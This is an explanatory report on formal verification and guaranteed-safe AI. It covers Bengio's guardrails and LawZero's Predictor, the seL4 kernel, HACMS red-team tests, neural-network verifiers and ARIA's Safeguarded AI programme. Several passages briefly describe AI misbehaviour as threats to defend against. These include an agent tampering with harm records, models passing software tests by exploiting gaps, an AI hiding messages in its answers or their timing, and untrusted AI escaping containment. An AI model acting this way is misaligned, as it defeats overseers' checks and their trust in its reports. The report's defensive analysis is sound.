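Another result covers an agent that tampers with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" predict exactly the same data, so the evidence never favours either one. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

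All of this assumes exact posterior weights, which are usually impossible to compute, so in practice a neural network would estimate them. Bengio and colleagues list correcting for the network's errors, and stopping an agent from learning to exploit them, as open problems. An inspector could confirm that the theorem is correct, but would have no proof that the deployed network's estimates satisfy it. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of early 2025 researchers had tried these inference methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate.

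### LawZero's Predictor

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million from philanthropic donors, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* gives $30 million. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that researchers were building the system.

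LawZero's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), appeared in mid-2026. It analyses the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities. The paper presents a mathematical argument and reports no measurements of a trained Predictor. For an essential step, converting raw text into training data, it lists requirements but gives no finished algorithm.

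That step would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The Predictor could then learn from what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without treating it as fact or imitating it. Training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A system that forecasts bank runs might otherwise score well by predicting runs that its own forecasts cause. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of past data, so it could not raise its score this way during training.

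The main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set threshold even behind a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian ones. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. If the share is one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the limit is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the limit is 1, and the theorem gives no assurance.

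They illustrate why the share should be small with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one in 100 Predictors makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors within a single network often have a common cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one form of manipulation could make thousands of these errors at once, so the real share could be far larger.

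LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, says that under clearly stated conditions the chance of ending up with a dangerous system is extremely small. That claim depends heavily on the conditions. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that their share is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. They also say that the requirement on training is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour, so inspectors would need evidence of how a state had trained its Predictor. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

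### Proofs about the network itself

A developer could also prove properties of a trained network directly. The network's weights define a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, and a proof about that function needs no separate world model.

For example, a tiny network might decide how fast a gas plant changes its output. Its inputs are the target and the current output, each as a fraction of the plant's maximum. One neuron computes the target minus the current output, or zero if the result is negative. Another computes the current output minus the target, again with zero in place of a negative result. The network adds the two values, and the specification requires that the sum never exceed 1. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, but this shows only that the sum is at most 2. A full proof must also show that the two neurons can never both be above zero.

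This kind of reasoning is much harder for larger networks. With 100 such neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of active and inactive ones. Interpretability could help by showing that a network consists of parts with distinct functions, which a prover could then handle separately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this might allow an analysis common in safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in a million uses. But the parts of a single network learn from the same data, so it would be hard to show that their failures are independent.

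Such a proof still doesn't cover blackouts. To cover them without a separate world model, researchers would have to find the network's learned model of the grid in its weights, show that this model is accurate enough, and prove that the network acts on it safely. Dalrymple and colleagues already expect an understandable AI system to be harder to produce than an understandable world model, and this approach would require understanding both the system and its internal model.

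Interpretability can also provide evidence that falls short of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between diagnosing whether a network is trustworthy, making it more trustworthy, and guaranteeing that it is. They expect a guarantee only from converting the network into verified code. Examining a network and finding no sign of deception is a diagnosis. A proof covering every input would go further and rule out any planted backdoor that broke the specification. But an inspector would need the network's weights to check the proof, and a state might refuse to hand them over.

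### Comparing the guarantees

Some kinds of guarantee that Definition 3.1 accepts are more useful to an inspector than others. A sound bound can be as easy to check as a finished proof if, like the grid certificate, it comes with a complete derivation from stated assumptions. A guarantee that holds only in the limit is much less useful. Under the harm bound for independent data, a developer with a billion observations could claim to have passed the point where the guarantee begins, and an inspector could not confirm or refute this.

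| Design | Object proved | Strength of guarantee | Can a stranger check it mechanically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code (Tegmark and Omohundro) | The program meets its written specification | Proof | Yes, with the program, specification and proof |
| Harm bound for independent data (Bengio and colleagues) | After enough data, the cautious theory does not understate the risk | Convergence in the limit | The theorem, but not whether there are enough data |
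| Harm bound for any data (Bengio and colleagues) | With a chosen probability, the guardrail never understates the risk of an action | Sound bound, if the true theory is on the list and α is small enough | The theorem, but not a neural network's estimates |
| LawZero's Predictor (Bengio and colleagues) | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | Bound with two unknown factors; accuracy only in the limit | The algebra, but not the size of the factors |
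| Direct proof about a network | The outputs obey a stated rule for every permitted input | Proof or sound bound | Yes, with the weights, rule and proof |

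## What has been proved so far, and how far is that from a frontier model?

Of the guarantees in the table above, only the proof that a program meets its specification has long been used in practice. Researchers have verified most of an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, and a helicopter has flown with that kernel on board while professional hackers tried to take control. Provers can also verify narrow properties of trained neural networks, but those networks are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Nobody appears to have proved a meaningful safety property of a frontier language model.

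### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls what each program can access, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can often take over the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the functions that must run with full privileges. In July 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's code always behaves as its specification says, a property called functional correctness. Klein and colleagues (2009) believed theirs was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

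The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies what each request to the kernel should achieve. A more detailed one, generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, specifies how the kernel should do it. The third is the code itself, written in C. The researchers proved that the C code can do only what the detailed description permits, and that the detailed description permits only what the abstract one permits.

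Because of this, later proofs took much less work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that it took only 7.4 person-months to prove that no program can alter data without authorisation. The team could reason about the abstract description, and the result then also held for the code.

Proving the original seL4 kernel correct took far more work than writing it. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. It left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and 20.5 to prove it correct, including nine spent on general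 tools. Security proofs took another 4.1, for a total of about 27. They expected that a team using the same methods could build and verify a new kernel in eight person-years.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification then found another 144. Many of the faults the project uncovered were simple slips such as typos, but they were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

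Klein and colleagues calculate a cost of $362 per line of code, or $127 for a team repeating the work. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. Even the highest level does not require a formal link between the design and the code.

At $127 a line, a million-line program would cost $127 million to build and verify if the effort grew in proportion to the program's length, but in practice it has grown faster. One reason may be that each new feature can disturb facts on which the rest of the proof depends. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing such facts, called invariants, which must stay true whatever the kernel does. When the team redesigned how the kernel schedules programs, verifying the change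 took nine person-months.

The team keeps the proofs current with an automated system that rechecks them after every change to the code. The seL4 project's *Fact Sheet* reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. This is the project's own tally, and it covers only machines that satisfy the proofs' assumptions. For example, the proof that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another assumes that only the timer can interrupt the processor, so programs have to check at intervals whether a device has new data. An inspector would have to confirm that each machine was set up this way, because the kernel also runs with other interrupts enabled.

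### Verified software under attack

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, starting with a hobbyist's quadcopter. Researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code with formal methods, according to DARPA (2025). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports proofs that attackers could not exploit errors in how the software used memory, that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender, and that every valid message that reached it would eventually get to the motor controller.

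A red team with full access to the source code and design documents then had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, but failed. Cofer and colleagues (2018), who built the software, add that the team also had their models, analysis results and compiled code. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and the proofs offered no protection against radio jamming.

The next test resembled the problem of containing an untrusted AI system. The researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, which they divided into two partitions. One held the verified software that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. During one flight, it used this access to destroy the camera program, but the quadcopter's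 flight functions continued normally. After six weeks, the team had not broken out of the partition.

Boeing installed a similar arrangement on its Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, and its own engineers did most of the conversion. Later the researchers added a verified *geofence*, a monitor that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. Neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera supplied with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave the area. At the end of the programme, the red team attacked while two test pilots were on board and failed again. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since.

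The partition and the geofence work without any proof about the software they restrain. An AI system could replace the camera program, and the proof would still hold. But this method works only when limiting access or movement is enough to prevent the harm. For example, the geofence could keep an AI pilot inside its area, but it would not ensure that the pilot flies safely there.

The six weeks of failed attacks are useful evidence about the proofs' assumptions, which no proof can check, but they are still a test and do not add to what the proofs establish. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA notes that this kind of verification does not address phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or signals that leak physically from a chip. It estimates that the attacks verification does address account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

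Fisher and colleagues also compare the effort and speed of verified systems. These are five of the eight on their list:

| System | Size | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, without the general tools | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert, a compiler for C | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | Its output runs 12% slower than that of a standard compiler at a common setting |
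| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% slower |

Apart from seL4 and CompCert, these are research prototypes. Fisher and colleagues explain that verified code is not inherently slower than unverified code. Programmers usually gain speed by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof. The researchers therefore stopped adding them once performance was good enough, but a developer racing competitors might keep going.

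In 2017 the most demanding methods could handle programs of about 100,000 lines. Automatic tools can handle much larger programs, but they prove much less about them. Facebook's Infer checked the company's entire mobile code base in four hours but ruled out only two kinds of programming error.

### Proofs about trained networks

Klein and colleagues designed seL4 so that they could verify it. Nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network, so a verifier has to work with whatever training produced.

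Most tools for verifying networks start with a set of possible inputs and calculate the range each neuron's value must fall in. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool divides the inputs into cases and tries again. For the tiny power-plant network in the previous section, it would split the inputs into those where the target is above the current output and those where it is below. In each case one neuron is zero, so the tool can prove the limit of 1.

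Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). One long-standing benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. A typical task is to prove that a network's score for the advice "no conflict" stays within a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A single proof covers every combination of speeds, distances and angles that meets those conditions.

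For larger networks, the properties are usually much narrower. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is among the largest networks that the competition has used. Entrants try to determine whether tiny changes to the pixels of one particular picture could change the label that the network gives it, and the result applies only to that picture.

Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

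A faster verifier would not be enough to close this gap. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write the property as a few inequalities because each input is a physical quantity. A language model's input is text, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the answers that would help someone build a chemical weapon. Similar texts also can't conveniently be checked together as a region, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Testing every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of only 20 items.

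One line of research tries to shorten proofs by understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. If each number is between 0 and 63, a computer can try all 16.8 million lists of four numbers, but there are more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

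Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. The strategies relied to varying degrees on an account of the network's inner workings. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but a more faithful account gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. The main obstacle was that the account never matched the weights exactly. A proof has to assume the worst about each small mismatch, and these worst-case errors add up, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out.

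In a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on a more abstract kind of arithmetic. Their proofs took about 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This is real progress, but on a problem where the correct answer for every input is already known. With a frontier model, researchers would first have to find out what it is computing.

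Certificates for neural controllers avoid some of this difficulty, because the proof concerns a physical system's behaviour and a controller can be small. One network controls the system and another serves as the function V from the grid example. Published demonstrations have mostly involved systems with a handful of variables, such as a pendulum that has to be kept upright. A simple verifier that divides each variable's range into 100 parts must check 10,000 combinations for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA calls such certificates a promising alternative where a direct proof may be infeasible, including for a network that keeps a power grid stable. Certificates for a system of that size remain a research aim.

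### Proofs written by AI

AI systems' ability to write proofs has advanced much faster than researchers' ability to prove things about AI systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a language with its own small proof checker. It learned by trial and error, using the checker to test its attempts. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written, many of them with Lean proofs. A checker can fully verify the Lean proofs, but mathematicians have to read the other arguments.

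Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. In mathematics this is usually manageable, because the objects have exact definitions. Proving software correct also requires a specification that captures what users need and a proof that reflects how the programming language and the processor actually behave. According to ARIA's call, the behaviour of many processors is specified only in prose documents that are hundreds of pages long and can be ambiguous.

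*Vericoding* means giving an AI system a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three languages. According to ARIA's call, off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones should do better.

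The models did best in Dafny, the language whose certificates a suspicious government would find hardest to accept. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, a large program that an inspector would normally have to trust. A Lean proof contains enough detail for a small checker to confirm every step.

The benchmark also gives the model the specification, which a human might get wrong. Because its tasks are separate, it does not test whether a model can maintain invariants throughout a large program, which was the main work in the first stage of the seL4 proof. Ammann's thesis illustrates how much further writing code has advanced than verifying it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without human help, a job that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proving the copy correct would be a separate and much larger task.

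Better AI provers would make a proof-carrying system easier to build, because the same AI can choose code that is easy to verify. It has no such choice when proving a trained AI system safe, because the weights are already fixed. Nobody has written down the property that a general-purpose assistant should satisfy, either. Even a prover of unlimited skill could not make up for a missing specification or a wrong world model, but it could help people test a draft specification by finding unintended ways to satisfy it, such as the negative withdrawal from the cash machine.

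In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggests that AI companies could also use verification tasks to train their models. A model can sometimes pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them. Requiring proofs would prevent this, though a model could still exploit a badly written specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has been the largest attempt to build the complete design, from world model to gatekeeper. It began in 2024 with £59 million in funding and three strands. One would develop the mathematical languages and tools, another would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results in industry.

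The first strand funded 22 theory projects, mostly at British universities. Their subjects included certificates based on supermartingales, the quantities used in the grid proof. ARIA asked the researchers to produce a common language for writing world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. The language's definition was meant to be about as long as a dissertation. By August 2026 ARIA listed seven of the projects as closed and 15 as active.

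In April 2025 nine teams received funding to prepare practical applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes how one of them took on a version of the grid problem. Britain's future grid will include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, and small changes in when they draw power could free as much energy as several large power stations produce. AI could coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. The Oxford team set out to write the safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. This work was preparation for a second phase, which was supposed to put AI systems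 with quantitative guarantees into use.

For the machine-learning strand, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals, and the final call opened in June 2025. In November, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the strand. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme needed, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. He had also concluded that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

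This reason does not imply that guaranteed-safe AI had proved impossible. But the cancellation ended the programme's plan to train its own AI systems for the workflow, and left that part of the design to companies whose products ARIA does not control. Ammann's thesis acknowledges this dependence and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of the industrial applications as well. That phase had aimed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. On its programme page, ARIA says that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only from the AI system behind it, so it helps little if people can get an equally powerful system elsewhere.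 The nine existing projects would continue to their scheduled end, and a few could be extended.

Ammann set out the new plan in her thesis of May 2026, after she succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser. The plan moved the £18 million into tools and gave the programme until the end of 2027. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on one large proof at once. The agents would share a database that can require a proof before accepting a change. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which much database software still uses.

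Cybersecurity became the first application. ARIA's call cites AI's growing skill at finding software weaknesses, with the example of 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Dalrymple had already proposed a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the public internet instead of dedicated wires. A proof for such a firewall would be closer to seL4's than to a proof about blackouts, because it would not need a model of the weather or of human behaviour.

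The call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build verified software, and one independent red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose a harder target. The red team can follow development throughout. This repeats the HACMS experiment at a much faster pace, and it should show how much AI can reduce the cost of building verified software.

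By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set a start date of 1 September, so the first cycle would have ended in late October. ARIA's mid-November programme page reports no outcome from that cycle. ARIA was still accepting proposals for further blue teams and planned to notify the latest applicants on 30 November.

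## Can harm in the open world be captured in a formal model?

ARIA now concentrates on proofs about software, which need little or no model of the world outside the computer. But many of the harms that treaty parties would most want to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic, happen in that world. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can describe these harms mathematically, let alone prove that an AI system will not cause them. The critics appear to be right for now about new pathogens and mass manipulation. Still, developers can often specify something narrower, such as which DNA sequences a machine may produce, and a proof that the machine meets that specification would block some routes to catastrophe.

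Nora Ammann considers the most substantive critiques to be Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), she argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't claim that it is certain to succeed or that it could address every AI risk.

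### Proofs about an imperfect model

Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, whereas AI systems act in a physical world that no set of symbols fully describes. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to rule out design errors in the landing computer's software. The tool could not show that the computer's transistors would work, or that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so eliminating every software fault would have reduced the failure rate to only about 40%.

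Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be so valuable that somebody would already have produced one if it were practical. Ammann replies that passenger aviation and railways already use guarantees of this general kind. These guarantees are narrower than the ones Dickson has in mind. For example, signalling software can be proved never to clear two trains into the same section of track, but this prevents collisions only if the trains stop at red signals, which the proof has to assume.

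Ammann accepts that no model is perfect, but replies that a cautious model can be correct without being exact. For example, it could predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

This largely answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. Dickson notes that when Google scientists mapped one-millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. An exact simulation might need data of that kind, but a bound may not. Conservation of energy, for example, means that a 2-kilowatt heater can warm 1,000 litres of water by no more than about 1.7°C in an hour, wherever the individual molecules start. Such a bound is much harder to find for a living body or a society, because no comparable law limits how ill a new virus can make people.

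Ammann's example of a useful rough model is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified a limit on the error in this approximation. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee. A certificate against catastrophe also has to hold the first time, whereas the robot only loses a point when it misjudges a bounce.

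Human behaviour is harder to model than the behaviour of rubber. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of it would itself be an AI system with human-level general intelligence. They propose instead to allow for a range of possible actions, as with the surge in demand at half-time. How much of a drawback this is depends on how wide the range is.

Suppose an AI system manages the cash of a bank with a million customers, who each have £1,000 on deposit. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of withdrawing everything on a given day, the bank will pay out about £10 million that day. The chance of it paying out more than £10.6 million is less than one in ten million. But customers don't act independently once a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. A model that lets them do anything has to allow for all of them withdrawing at once, so the bank is guaranteed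 to be able to pay them only if it holds the full £1 billion in cash. This guarantee is sound but useless, because the bank could not lend any of its deposits.

Logicians call such a guarantee vacuous. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous models are feasible. Ammann partly agrees for cases like the bank's. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out over large numbers.

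The bank could still get a useful guarantee by changing its rules. If it caps total withdrawals at £20 million a day and starts each day with that much cash, it cannot run out, whatever its customers believe, though some may have to wait for their money. The proof then depends on a rule the bank enforces rather than on a theory of how rumours spread.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that many of the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to model only one way of causing harm, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. An AI system could also correct its plan as it went along, without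 having a model that people could audit.

Their other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers behavioural tests, which rely on such assumptions too. But if nobody can write an adequate model of how a virus spreads, the treaty partners have no proof to check and therefore no certificate, even if the alternatives are no better.

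They would also use the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule to adjust the final bound for the chance that the model is wrong. This takes more care against an intelligent adversary than it did for the grid. An AI system that searches for unusual strategies may steer the world towards situations that the model describes badly. Evidence that the model is rarely wrong in ordinary operation would then be of little use for estimating ε.

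The same problem affects the probabilities inside a guarantee. Dickson objects that a proof limiting a DNA machine to a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be much less interesting than a proof that it never makes one. Ammann answers that there is a wide range between certainty and an estimate, and that a proven limit on a probability can be very useful. Such a limit is useful for component failures, which nobody controls. But if a screening system misses one harmful order in a million, an attacker who can try ten million variations will almost certainly get one through. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every order an attacker could place, and can use probabilities only for events the attacker cannot choose.

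Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help with modelling. Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs, but thinks major help with modelling would come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help much sooner, for example by pointing out contradictions in a draft model. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, as both expected. Drafting a model is a similar task if the science already exists, but someone still has to do experiments to get any missing measurements.

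### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, a verifier would still need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept and that people disagree about borderline cases. Some of the formal definitions researchers have proposed compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so the result depends on which alternative is used. An AI lifeguard that ignores a drowning swimmer causes no harm if the alternative is that the system does nothing. Using what a competent lifeguard would do as the alternative avoids this result, but the specification then has to define competence.

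Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so proving that the chatbot never gives harmful advice would take an extremely detailed world model. If a developer instead required that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network that nobody can interpret. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, and a developer cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech.

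Ammann thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and she doesn't expect guaranteed safe AI to produce safe chatbots. This is a large concession, because a treaty on advanced AI would have to cover general-purpose models, which people mostly use through language.

A developer might try to replace harm with something easier to measure. The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an AI system searches for a drug among a million molecules, of which 10,000 are toxic. A computer test catches 99.9% of the toxic ones, so ten of them pass, along with the 990,000 harmless molecules. A molecule chosen at random from those that pass has about one chance in 99,000 of being toxic. But if the system chooses the one with the strongest effect on the body of those that pass, and the toxic molecules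 have the strongest effects, it will choose one of the ten, even though the test is as accurate as before.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at optimising or planning. Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences. Someone who always orders salad may like it or may be following a doctor's advice.

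However, a specification can prevent harm without defining it, by stating a condition under which the harm cannot happen. Ammann would specify which states a particular system may enter, and describe the task separately. She also discusses the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which a capable but untrusted controller works alongside a simpler backup. The verifier checks only that, over the next two steps or so, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can bring it to safety, so nobody has to prove that the capable controller behaves well.

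Suppose an AI system is driving a train towards the end of a line at 30 metres per second, and the train can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second every second. If the AI system accelerates as hard as it can for two seconds, the train covers 62 metres and reaches 32 metres per second. The backup then needs another 512 metres to stop the train. So if at least 574 metres of track remain, the AI system may do anything for those two seconds. The verifier needs only reliable figures for the brakes and the length of the track, not a definition of good driving.

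A backup controller works for a train because the train can stop. It cannot retrieve a virus that has been released into the air or make people forget a secret, so in these cases the system has to be safe before it acts. The method also needs a known set of recoverable states, which engineers can calculate for a train but nobody can calculate for a political crisis.

Ammann proposes a different limit for an AI system that might hide messages in its answers, perhaps to manipulate people. If a proof shows that a task has only one correct solution, the system can either give that solution or decline to answer, so its response conveys at most one bit of information. If several solutions are acceptable, designers could limit how much information the choice between them can carry. A choice among 1,024 acceptable answers can carry 10 bits, so a hundred such choices could carry 1,000 bits, or about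 125 characters of text.

One reader of Ammann's reply asked how anybody could make a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that messages below a certain number of bits can't harm people, and restricting use of the AI system to such messages. That commenter admitted that nobody knows what the number should be, and that the system could convey extra information through the timing of its answers. A verifier might prove that a system stays within such a limit, but showing that the limit is low enough to keep people safe would require evidence about people. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot would exceed any such limit within a few sentences.

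### Attacks on the hardware

Verified software runs on physical machines, which may not behave as the proof assumes. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It can satisfy a specification that requires it to accept only the right password. But an attacker who measures how long it takes to answer can tell how many letters are correct. With 26 options for each letter, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

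The remedy is to add time to the model. The programmer makes the program check all eight letters every time, and the proof shows that it takes the same number of steps whatever the user types. This makes the program slightly slower and requires a new assumption, that each step takes the processor the same time. An attacker might then measure the chip's power consumption, which would have to be added to the model too.

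Software can also interfere with the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance changes the bits in a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to access. A proof that the operating system keeps programs apart doesn't cover this attack if the proof assumes that memory always keeps what was written to it.

In another comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro writes that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can use only the intended digital channels. Proofs that cover physical attacks also require a model of the device and a definition of what the attacker can do, and he says that such proofs would go beyond today's common practice. Ammann also limits the approach to containing AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Otherwise, a system might use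 an effect that is missing from everybody's model.

Physical attacks therefore limit what a proof about software establishes, but the proof is still useful because many physical attacks require someone to get near the machine, while hackers can attack it over a network from the other side of the world. Under a treaty, however, the party with the most to gain from cheating may own both the machine and the building it's in.

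### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out complete control of advanced AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* bases this conclusion partly on limits to what anyone can verify or compute. One well-known limit is Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It states that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program does has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't.

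No verifier can determine, for every possible cash machine program, whether it can overdraw an account. For any program P, we could write a withdrawal program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, subtracts the requested amount without checking the balance. This program can overdraw an account if and only if P finishes, so a verifier that worked for every withdrawal program could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

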